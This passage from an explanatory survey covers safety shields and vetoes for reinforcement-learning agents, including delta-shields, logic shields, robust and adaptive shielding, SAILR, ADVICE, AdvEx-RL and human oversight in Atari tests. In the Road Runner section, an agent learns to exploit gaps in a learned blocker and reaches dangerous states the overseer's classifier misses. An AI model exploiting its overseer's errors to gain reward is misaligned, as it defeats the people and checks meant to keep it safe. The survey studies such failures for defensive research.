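With one or two ghosts, the shield raised the task success rate considerably. With three or four, it raised the score, but the agent still rarely or never cleared the maze. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can encircle the player, and that a shield with a 10-step horizon can't prevent this for long enough. In the largest maze, the shielded agent must have collected at least 84 dots in an average episode to score 340 despite the penalty for getting caught. The shield evidently kept it alive longer, but not long enough to finish. Computing that shield took about five and a half hours on one processor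 core.

In the other test, a forklift in a simulated warehouse had to collect packages from the shelves and take them to the exit while avoiding other forklifts in narrow corridors. It earned 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and again lost 1 point per step. It also earned 500 points for delivering everything and lost 500 for a collision. Here, Jansen and colleagues varied how much of the floor the shield covered.

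| Crossings shielded | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −186 | 16% |
| The 2 nearest the exit | −28 | 31% |
| The 8 nearest the exit | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more crossings made little difference, presumably because most of the danger was near the exit, where all the forklifts had to go. A shield that covers only the most dangerous part of a board may therefore provide most of the benefit.

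Both tests show that a shield can greatly help a learner that would otherwise keep getting caught. Jansen and colleagues did not compare different values of delta, so the tests don't show how much each extra degree of caution reduces task success. The unshielded agents were also weak baselines. An agent that wins only 4% of its games against a single ghost on a 9 by 7 board has learned very little, and a better learner might have gained less from the shield.

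### How permitted risks add up

If each step carries a 1% risk of harm, the probability of harm over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over 500 steps it exceeds 99%. A delta-shield does not limit this cumulative risk, because it computes the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but then permits another risky action at the next step.

A shield can permit actions that are each acceptable on their own but together carry too much risk, as an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows. The agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a safe action or a shortcut that causes harm with a probability of 10%. The third stage offers only one action, which also carries a risk of 10%. If the agent takes the shortcut in the first stage and the safe action in the second, its total risk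 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The lowest possible risk is 10%. With a delta of 0.5, the shield permits the first shortcut because half of 19% is less than 10%. The same calculation applies in the second stage, so the shield permits that shortcut too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so the shield has failed if the designer wanted to keep the total below 20%.

The delta-shield can also be too strict. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses four times between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes harm with a probability of 10%. The designer accepts a total risk of 10%, so the agent may take B once. But because A has no risk, a delta-shield blocks B every time. Another shield might permit B whenever the agent could still stay within 10% by taking A from then on, but it would permit B all four times, and the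 total risk could reach 34%. To permit exactly one use of B, the shield has to remember whether the agent has already taken it.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices under a delta-shield can make harm likely. They describe a stricter alternative that computes each action's risk assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards, and blocks the action if that risk exceeds a limit. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but may leave the agent with no permitted action.

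### Why a probabilistic limit forces a compromise

An absolute veto that keeps the agent in the winning region guarantees safety while interfering as little as possible. Probabilistic guarantees have no comparable notion of a maximally permissive policy, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), another version of the delta-shield paper.

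*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses a small example to prove that no shield can combine the two under a probabilistic limit. The environment first moves the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a reckless one, which is certain to cause harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 50%.

| Policy | Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of harm | Within the limit |
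|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | Careful | 0% | Yes |
| 2 | Reckless | Careful | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | Careful | Reckless | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | Reckless | Reckless | 100% | No |

Suppose the agent goes left and proposes the reckless action. It could be following policy 2, which is within the limit, or policy 4, which isn't. The shield can't distinguish them, because they differ only in what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with policy 2. If it permits the action, it must block the reckless action on the right to keep policy 4 from exceeding the limit, and this interferes with policy 3. Every shield that guarantees the limit must therefore override at least one acceptable policy. With an extra random step at the start, the same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%.

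The conflict disappears when the limit is zero. A policy that is reckless on either side then breaks the limit, so the shield can block every reckless action without overriding an acceptable policy.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

The paper proposes several shields that keep one of the two properties and give up part of the other. They all record the agent's earlier choices.

The *optimistic shield* gives the agent a risk budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. In the three-stage example with a limit of 20%, the budget is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which uses 9 points. The second shortcut would use another 8.1 points (9 points times the 90% chance that the agent gets that far). Only 1 point is left, so the shield blocks the second shortcut, and the total risk stays at 19%.

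The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest possible risk, here 27.1%, and permits only the safest actions until the agent has lowered this risk to the limit, a reduction of 7.1 percentage points. Taking the safe action in the first stage lowers the highest possible risk by 8.1 points to 19%, so the shield permits the shortcut in the second stage. But it blocks the shortcut in the first stage, even for an agent that would have taken the safe action in the second, although both orders carry the same total risk of 19%.

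The optimistic shield no longer guarantees the limit when chance splits the run into branches. On the left-or-right board, the agent's budget is 50 points. A reckless action on the left uses all 50, because the agent gets there half of the time, and the shield permits it by assuming that the agent would have been careful on the right. On the right, it makes the opposite assumption and permits the reckless action there too. The shield therefore permits Policy 4, which is reckless on both sides and makes harm certain. The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been reckless on the other side, so it permits only careful actions. In general, the pessimistic shield guarantees the limit but overrides many acceptable policies, which the optimistic shield never does.

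A *saturated shield* guarantees that risk stays within the limit, and would lose that guarantee if it permitted any additional policy. On the left-or-right board, one saturated shield permits the reckless action only on the left, and another only on the right. A third permits it with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. None of them is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

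The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists but gives no general algorithm for computing one, so it approximates one from records of the agent's behavior. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one at a time and permits each if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early may prevent the shield from permitting a useful one later.

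The agent can also collect these records while it runs. In this *online* version, the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield within an episode would be quicker but would void the guarantee. On the left-or-right board, for example, the shield would then permit a reckless action in the first episode on whichever side the agent reached, so harm would be certain for an agent following policy 4.

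The paper tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power management task and two drone delivery tasks, using greedy, timid and random agents. All four tasks have a policy with zero risk, so the ordinary delta-shield permitted no risky action, just like an absolute veto. The paper therefore also tested an *additive* delta-shield, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk instead of their ratio. The table shows the results for the greedy agent, which ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

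| Shield | Corridor | Power management | Small drone board | Large drone board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% / 100% | 47.9% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 91.2% / 100% |
| Absolute veto | 0% / 2% | 0% / 77% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 16% |
| Additive delta-shield | 12.5% / 74% | 47.9% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 13.9% / 92% |
| Optimistic | 12.5% / 100% | 16.5% / 100% | 24.2% / 100% | 58.6% / 97% |
| Built from records | 12.5% / 97% | 9.7% / 91% | 20.0% / 66% | 20.0% / 74% |

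The absolute veto blocked 98% of the agent's choices in the corridor, although the agent was already within the limit there without a shield. The shield built from records kept the agent within the limit in every task and permitted far more actions than the absolute veto. The online version permitted slightly fewer, and the pessimistic shield was about as strict as the absolute veto.

The additive delta-shield was unpredictable. In two tasks it did nothing even though the agent exceeded the limit. But on the large drone board, it was safer and more permissive than the shield built from records. A shield without a guarantee can therefore work better in a particular case, but the designer can't rely on it.

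The paper did not report task success, and the share of permitted choices is only an indirect sign of it. The advantage of the shield built from records over the absolute veto also depended on the agent. With a random agent on the large drone board, the shield permitted 76.6% of choices and the veto 76.2%.

The new shields require little enough computation to run on small boards. In most cases, the shield built from records approached its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data, and even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second. But they all require an accurate model of the environment, including its probabilities.

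*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, presents another shield with a strict guarantee. It similarly requires the designer to know the part of the environment's dynamics that affects safety. Shields for environments with unknown probabilities need different methods.

### Making risky actions less likely

A shield can also make a risky action less likely without ruling it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for agents with unreliable sensors. A conventional shield's rules require a yes-or-no input for whether an obstacle is present, so it rounds a 60% sensor reading up to "yes" and a 40% reading down to "no". A *probabilistic logic shield* uses the percentages directly.

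The designer writes the safety rules as a short logic program with probabilities attached. In the main example by Yang and colleagues, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with a probability of 80%, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 90%. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the probability of each action under the agent's policy by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

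$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{+}$ is the shielded one. Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake, braking is always safe, and the agent's policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. The products are 0.14 for accelerating and 0.5 for braking. After rescaling, the car accelerates 22% of the time, and the probability of a safe action rises from 64% to 84%.

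Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. But it may be only slightly safer. If the agent's policy accelerates 99% of the time, the shielded policy still does so 96.5% of the time, even though accelerating usually causes a crash. A delta-shield would block accelerating in this case for any positive delta, because braking has no risk.

To deal with this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. The penalty is zero for a perfectly safe policy and grows as the policy becomes more dangerous, so the agent gradually learns not to prefer risky actions in the first place. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight, so the method again relies partly on tuning. In the experiments, a moderate weight worked best for both safety and reward.

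Yang and colleagues tested the logic shield on a game with stationary fires, a Pac-Man game with moving ghosts and a car racing game. They compared it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, without a shield, and with a conventional shield that rejects unsafe actions. Both shields used the same sensors, which were more than 99% accurate. Agents with the logic shield still broke the safety rules, but 51% less often than unshielded agents and 24.5% less often than agents with the conventional shield. Their rewards were also about 5% and 7% higher, respectively, so the added caution did not reduce task performance in these games.

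In the racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could carry the car off the track. The agent with the logic shield could learn to correct for this and halved the violations.

### Looking beyond the next step

A logic shield that checks only the next step can miss later dangers, as any one-step check can. On the ring board from the previous section, it would let the agent enter the dead end while the pursuer is two cells away. Yang and colleagues extended the logic program to check more steps ahead in Pac-Man. The reward and violation figures are relative to a common scale, and they did not report them for four steps.

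| Steps ahead | Size of the compiled program | Time per evaluation | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | | |

Extending the lookahead from one step to three cut violations by 30% and slightly raised the reward. But a fourth step increased the evaluation time to 27 seconds, which is far too long for training.

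*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) proposed learning the long-term risk from experience instead. The agent chooses between *options*, which are behaviors that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. An option is safe if every step in it is safe. For example, if an option takes five steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the option is safe with probability of about 0.95.

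The agent can't calculate this in advance because it has no model of where each step will lead. It therefore keeps an estimate for each option in each state and updates it after every step, much as Q-learning does with action values. The new target is

$$y = P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is the option, $\beta$ is the probability that it ends in the new state $s'$, and $\hat{P}$ is the current estimate. If the step just taken was safe with probability 0.9 and the option continues with an estimate of 0.8 for the rest of it, the target is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The one-step logic shield supplies the first factor, and the shield reweights options by the resulting estimates, as Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

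Ascari and colleagues tested this on two city maps. The larger map (43 by 43 cells) has a forbidden military zone, and in half the episodes pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller map (23 by 23 cells), the agent repeats its previous move with 30% probability at every step, so it may fail to stop or turn in time. They trained the safety estimates either beforehand or during the task.

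On the small map, every method learned to reach the goal almost optimally. Compared with one-step shielding, option shielding reduced violations by 75% when the agent learned the estimates during the task and by 98% when it had learned them beforehand.

On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield rarely broke a rule but never learned to reach the goal. An unshielded agent that chose single actions also failed, so the shield was probably not the cause. Unshielded agents that used options learned the task. Option shielding also solved it, with 87% fewer violations when the agent learned the estimates during the task and almost none when it had learned them beforehand. However, learning the estimates beforehand requires extra data, and the agent may break safety rules while collecting it.

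The conditions in these tests were favorable. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand, and the safety rules and sensors had no errors. The pedestrians stood in the agent's way but did not chase it. Against a pursuer, the method could still lead the agent into a trap, because each risk estimate covers only the steps until the option ends. An option that gets the agent safely to the next intersection counts as safe even if the agent can't escape from there.

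## Blocking actions without a reliable model

Most of the shields described so far rely on a supplied model of the environment. A designer without such a model can estimate one from data, learn the risk of each action directly from experience, or have a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions. All three approaches need examples of danger, and collecting them can cause harm.

### Allowing for errors in a learned model

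The delta-shield described earlier treats the observed share of each move as its true probability. But a ghost that went west in 2 of 100 observed moves could plausibly do so 5% of the time, and the shield would then permit actions more dangerous than it calculates.

*Robust shielding* replaces each estimated probability with a range and plans for the worst probabilities within it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw sample outcomes for every action in every state from a simulator. For each outcome, they then compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for a probability estimated from counts. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true values at once.

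The designer sets a limit on the probability of breaking the safety rule during the whole run. This limit is the agent's initial risk budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action $a$ and also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield permits the choice if the expected budget after the step is no larger than the current budget $y$, even under the worst probabilities in the set of possibilities $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$:

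$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; y$$

Each $v(s')$ must also be at least as large as the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from $s'$, so the agent always has a permitted choice.

Assigning budgets in advance solves the problem of the left-or-right board in the previous section, where a shield could not distinguish an acceptable policy from an unacceptable one. An agent that takes risks only on the left assigns its whole budget to the left before it lands on either side. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe under the worst-case probabilities. If the software computes the lowest risks exactly, the shield also doesn't reduce the best return that a safe policy can achieve.

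The same board shows the effect of uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows everything about the board except the chance of going left, and half of its samples went left. The limit on harm is still 50%, and the agent's objective is to be reckless on the left as often as possible. The table uses a 95% interval for the chance of going left.

| Samples | Range for the chance of going left | Highest permitted probability of the reckless action on the left |
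|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | 62% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 98% |

With a perfect model, the shield would permit the reckless action on the left every time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. They used a Pac-Man game, a 15 by 15 gridworld with bombs and a media-streaming task, each in two versions. In the standard Pac-Man game, the probability of a collision could be at most 5%. In a slippery version, where 10% of the player's moves went wrong, the limit was 50%.

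On slippery Pac-Man with few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. Where a robust shield existed, the agents met the limit in the tests. Their return started low and rose with the number of samples until it was close to that of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. A shield built on plain estimates often allowed a higher return but frequently failed to meet the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation ran only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the tests.

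The method needs a lot of data. A gridworld with 225 cells and five actions requires 22.5 million samples at the top of the tested range. Counting also can't show that an outcome is impossible. If a ghost never went south in 100 moves, the probability that it goes south next could still be as high as 3.6%. The designer therefore has to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

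The ranges also assume that the true probabilities stay fixed, so more samples don't help against an adversary that changes its behavior as it learns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games against an opponent to future work.

### When caution blocks the data a shield needs

Robust shielding needs a simulator that can start from any state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without one. The agent always begins at the start state. The designer supplies only the list of possible outcomes, and the software estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience.

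Every 1,000 episodes, the software updates its probability ranges and builds a new shield. The shield permits an action if the agent can afterwards keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

The designer can choose between a robust shield, which uses the top of each risk range, and an optimistic one, which uses the bottom. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it.

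A robust shield may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict. It blocks unexplored actions as well as dangerous ones because the top of the risk range is high for both, and the range for an unexplored action can't narrow until the agent takes it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. This leaves those steps unprotected, but agents that explored only permitted actions missed better routes on two of the five tasks.

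On most tasks, the agents broke the safety rule about as often during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The first update improved the model most. After one or two updates, most versions of the shield usually found at least one action that met the 5% limit.

Progress was slowest on the only task with a moving opponent, in which the agent's aircraft must avoid another aircraft that changes altitude at random. The final policies there were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, and robust shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route, and that frequent visits narrow the risk ranges along it. The shield then keeps the agent on this route even if an unexplored one would be safer.

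Brorholt and colleagues also varied how far ahead the shield looked. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. In the gravity task, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are more dangerous. Each table cell gives the final reward and then the share of unsafe episodes.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
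|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

In the gravity task, each gain in safety reduced the reward more than the one before. Extending the shield's lookahead from 6 to 50 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes by 34 percentage points and reduced the reward by about a fifth. Extending it from 100 to 200 steps cut the share by another 2.5 points and reduced the remaining reward by 85%. In the crossroads task, the agent switched roads all at once when the shield's lookahead reached the end.

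The effect of updating the shield more often depended on the task. In a task where the agent has to walk around a predator, rebuilding the shield every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.3 to −10.5. In another task, with holes to avoid and several goals, the same change raised the reward from 57 to 85.

### Comparing an action with a backup policy

A shield can also work without a full model if it has an estimate of each action's risk. *SAILR*, a method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), starts with a *backup policy*, such as braking until the robot stops. The backup policy must be safe from the start state, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

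SAILR compares two risks. One is the risk of taking the proposed action $a$ and then following the backup policy, written $\bar{Q}(s,a)$. The other is the risk of following the backup policy right away, written $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$. The backup policy takes over if the first exceeds the second by more than a margin $\eta$:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

Suppose the backup policy has a 30% risk in the current state, the proposed action has a 33% risk, and the margin is 5 percentage points. SAILR permits the action, whereas a fixed limit of 10% would block both options. If the backup policy is certain to fail, no action can be worse, so SAILR blocks nothing and the agent can try actions that might avoid failure. A delta-shield also uses relative risk, but it compares the proposed action with the safest available action.

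The paper proves a limit on the probability of harm, with later harm counting for less. For an agent under the shield, the probability is at most

$$\bar{Q}(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $s_0$ is the start state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\sigma$ allows for estimates that are too low. With a perfect estimate and no margin, the agent is at least as safe as the backup policy. But the agent can use the margin again at every step, so even a small one weakens the guarantee quickly. One of the experiments used a margin of 0.08 and a discount factor of 0.99, which adds 0.08 / 0.01 = 8 to the limit. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee is then empty.

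Another result is that the veto reduces the return by at most an amount proportional to the probability that the best policy would ever trigger it. A strict veto therefore reduces the return only slightly if the best policy stays away from danger.

The paper tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah. The point robot earned rewards for following a circle with a radius of 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the center line, so the path with the highest reward left the safe area. The robot's backup policy was to brake. All three versions of SAILR were safer and earned higher returns than the comparison methods, which put a limit on a separate harm score.

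The half-cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a certain height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the comparison methods, and its final return was comparable to that of constrained policy optimization, the best-known of them. A version that predicted only the next step prevented every violation in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. This was probably because the robot could reach states in which every action triggered the veto, so it could not learn to avoid the veto by choosing a better action in those states. A version that predicted 16 steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the shield.

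SAILR also depends on an accurate risk estimate. When the point robot's model used half the robot's true mass, violations mounted during training and the return fell. Raising the estimated risk gradually as the robot approached the boundary, instead of counting only actual violations, largely fixed this because the added caution made up for the model's error.

### Classifying actions from past accidents

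SAILR's designer has to supply a backup policy and a way to estimate its risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces *ADVICE*, which requires neither. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE then labels an action unsafe if it ended an episode in failure, and safe if it reached a goal or was the first action of an episode. It discards all other actions.

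A neural network then learns to turn each pair of state and action into a short list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training moves points with the same label closer together and points with different labels further apart. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE computes the point for the current state and that action, then finds the five nearest labeled points. By default, it permits the action if at least four of them are labeled safe.

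If the action fails this test, ADVICE tests a grid of alternatives and executes the one the agent values most among those that pass. If none passes, it executes the original action despite having rated it dangerous.

ADVICE also adjusts the number of safe neighbors it requires, between three and five. It compares the violation rate over the last 3 episodes with the rate over the last 25. It becomes stricter if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation higher, and relaxes if it is more than one standard deviation lower. ADVICE computes the standard deviation as $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ for a rate $\mu$, so it can relax only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a violation. The shield therefore can't relax once the agent has become fairly safe, though it can still become stricter.

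Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that navigates around obstacles and compared it with five other learners over episodes 1,000 to 2,000. ADVICE reduced violations by about 50% and reached the goal about as often as the others. It earned somewhat less reward because it drove around a wall of obstacles instead of through a gap in it. When the researchers doubled the time limit, the difference in reward nearly disappeared. A shield trained on one layout also more than halved violations on a similar one.

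The labels limit what ADVICE can learn about traps. On the ring board from earlier, the fatal mistake is entering the dead end, but the agent isn't caught until a few moves later. ADVICE would label the last move unsafe and discard the earlier mistake. It could still block the mistake if it lay close to unsafe points on the map, but the training doesn't ensure this.

### Training an adversary to find the danger

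An agent that tries to succeed encounters only some of the ways to fail. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, presents *AdvEx-RL*, a method that first trains an adversary to look for failures. Unlike the pursuers in earlier examples, this adversary is a second policy for the same robot, rewarded for breaking the safety rules.

During training, the adversary learns an action value for every action, as an ordinary agent does. Because the adversary is rewarded for causing harm, this value measures how much harm is likely to follow. The shield blocks a proposed action if the adversary's value for it exceeds a threshold, which the designer has to tune for each environment.

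A separate safety policy then chooses the replacement action. Rahman and colleagues train it to behave as differently as possible from the adversary. The training also favors actions with low estimated harm, since a policy that differs from the adversary may still crash in another way.

The adversary's values measure how dangerous a state is if the agent keeps acting as destructively as it can. A road next to a cliff therefore scores as very dangerous, even for a driver who would have no trouble staying on it. If the threshold is low, the shield keeps the agent off such roads. The method also assumes that the adversary has found the worst behavior and that every state offers at least one safe action. The second assumption fails in a dead end with a pursuer at the exit.

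The robot can also get stuck if the safety policy keeps moving it away from danger and the task policy keeps steering it back. Rahman and colleagues call this a deadlock and point out that it may be acceptable if the robot is expensive and is waiting for a human to rescue it.

AdvEx-RL was tested on navigation tasks against seven other methods, both under attacks that altered the agent's actions and under changes to the environment's dynamics. Its average safety score was over 75%. This score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation, so an agent that crashes three quarters of the way through every episode would score 75%, and one that is permanently deadlocked would score 100%. The evaluation therefore also includes a measure that takes into account the distance to the goal.

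### How much harm comes before protection

The safety results above mostly describe agents whose shield was already working. The methods differ greatly in how much harm can occur before the shield works.

| Method | Source of the data | Harm before the shield works |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state | Only in a simulator |
| Adaptive probabilistic shielding | The agent's own training, with an update every 1,000 episodes | Real violations from the first episode |
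| SAILR with a neural network | 10 million points covering all states and actions | Only in a simulator |
| ADVICE | 1,000 episodes without a shield | Up to 1,000 collisions |
| AdvEx-RL | An adversary trained to break the rules | As much as the adversary can cause |

The figure for ADVICE is an upper limit because a collision ends an episode. An ordinary learner would have had the same collisions in those episodes, so ADVICE is no worse than having no shield. But a comparison beginning at episode 1,000 leaves out the head start of the learners that penalized harm from the first episode.

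AdvEx-RL is practical only where crashes are cheap, which in most cases means a simulator.

### A person as the shield

A human overseer can block a dangerous action before anyone has collected data. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. At the time, they considered human oversight the only way to avoid every accident in complex real-world settings.

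Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of training, the overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then used the recorded decisions to train an image classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate the overseer. They set its threshold so that it would tend to block too many actions rather than too few. The blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

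The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game, and chose only those that the agent could avoid at the last moment.

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
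| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The veto did not seem to hinder learning. With it, the agents mastered Pong and earned far more reward overall than agents that received a penalty for catastrophes but could still cause them.

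The penalized agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, a trained agent still attempted one about once in 80 episodes. When Saunders and colleagues stopped the learning and had the agent always choose its top-rated action, it made no attempts. They attributed the earlier attempts to the agent forgetting about the danger as it kept learning. The blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

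In Road Runner, the agent found a way around an early version of the blocker. Dying at the right moment let it replay the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The blocker had probably seen too few examples of that position to classify it as dangerous. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

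The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent had tried many actions, and learning reinforced those that earned points and that the blocker wrongly allowed. This required no intention to deceive the blocker. Any learned shield faces this problem if the agent can gain reward from the shield's errors.

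The Pong blocker was more reliable. It stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Human labor was the main obstacle to wider use. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier has to see and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days, so a safer agent makes the overseer's job longer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they put the time at a year or more.

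The veto can also make examples rarer. In Space Invaders, the overseer first blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, and the agent responded by staying at the left edge, where it could not shoot any barrier. Waiting for it to try shooting the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started the agent in the middle or on the right in some episodes.

Later methods automated much of the overseer's work. ADVICE gets its labels from how episodes end, and AdvEx-RL follows a suggestion by Saunders and colleagues to seek out catastrophes so that examples are no longer rare. SAILR can look further ahead and prevent harm that a last-moment correction could not. The Atari tests had deliberately avoided such cases. Unlike the overseer, who could recognize harm on sight, these methods need someone to define it in advance.

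The later methods also don't rule out a failure like the one in Road Runner. After the first 1,000 episodes, ADVICE changes only the number of safe neighbors it requires and does not retrain its classifier. If the agent finds a rewarding but dangerous action that the classifier considers safe, even the strictest setting may allow it every time.

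## Choosing the action to take instead

After a veto, the agent still needs an action to take. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups the options into replacement, projection and masking. *Replacement* swaps the vetoed action for a safe one, such as a random or preset action. *Projection* swaps it for the most similar safe action. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a pre-shield does.

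Like any pre-shield, masking needs an agent that can accept a list of forbidden actions. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) describes changing what the agent observes, which also influences the choice in advance but works on any agent. For example, if the agent carries an item that is dangerous to use in its current situation, the designer can leave the item out of the observation. The change should be small, because an agent that sees a very different situation may act badly in the real one.

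| Action taken instead | What it requires | Cost of each decision | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best by Q-value | The agent's Q-values | Almost none | The second-best action is also dangerous |
| First safe action in a ranking | A ranking from the agent and a safety check | Up to one check per ranked action | The ranking contains no safe action |
| Random safe action | A safety check | One check per available action | The move ignores the task |
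| Fixed default | Nothing | Almost none | The default is unsafe in some states |
| Backup policy | A controller that stays safe | One run of the controller | It leads the agent away from its goal |
| Nearest safe action | A measure of how similar two actions are | An optimization problem | The agent stays at the edge of danger |
| Masking | A safety check and access to the agent | One check per available action | The mask also removes safe actions |

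### When the second-best action is no better

Suppose an agent and an adversary move at the same time on a board that includes these six cells. The goal is further to the right in the lower row.

```
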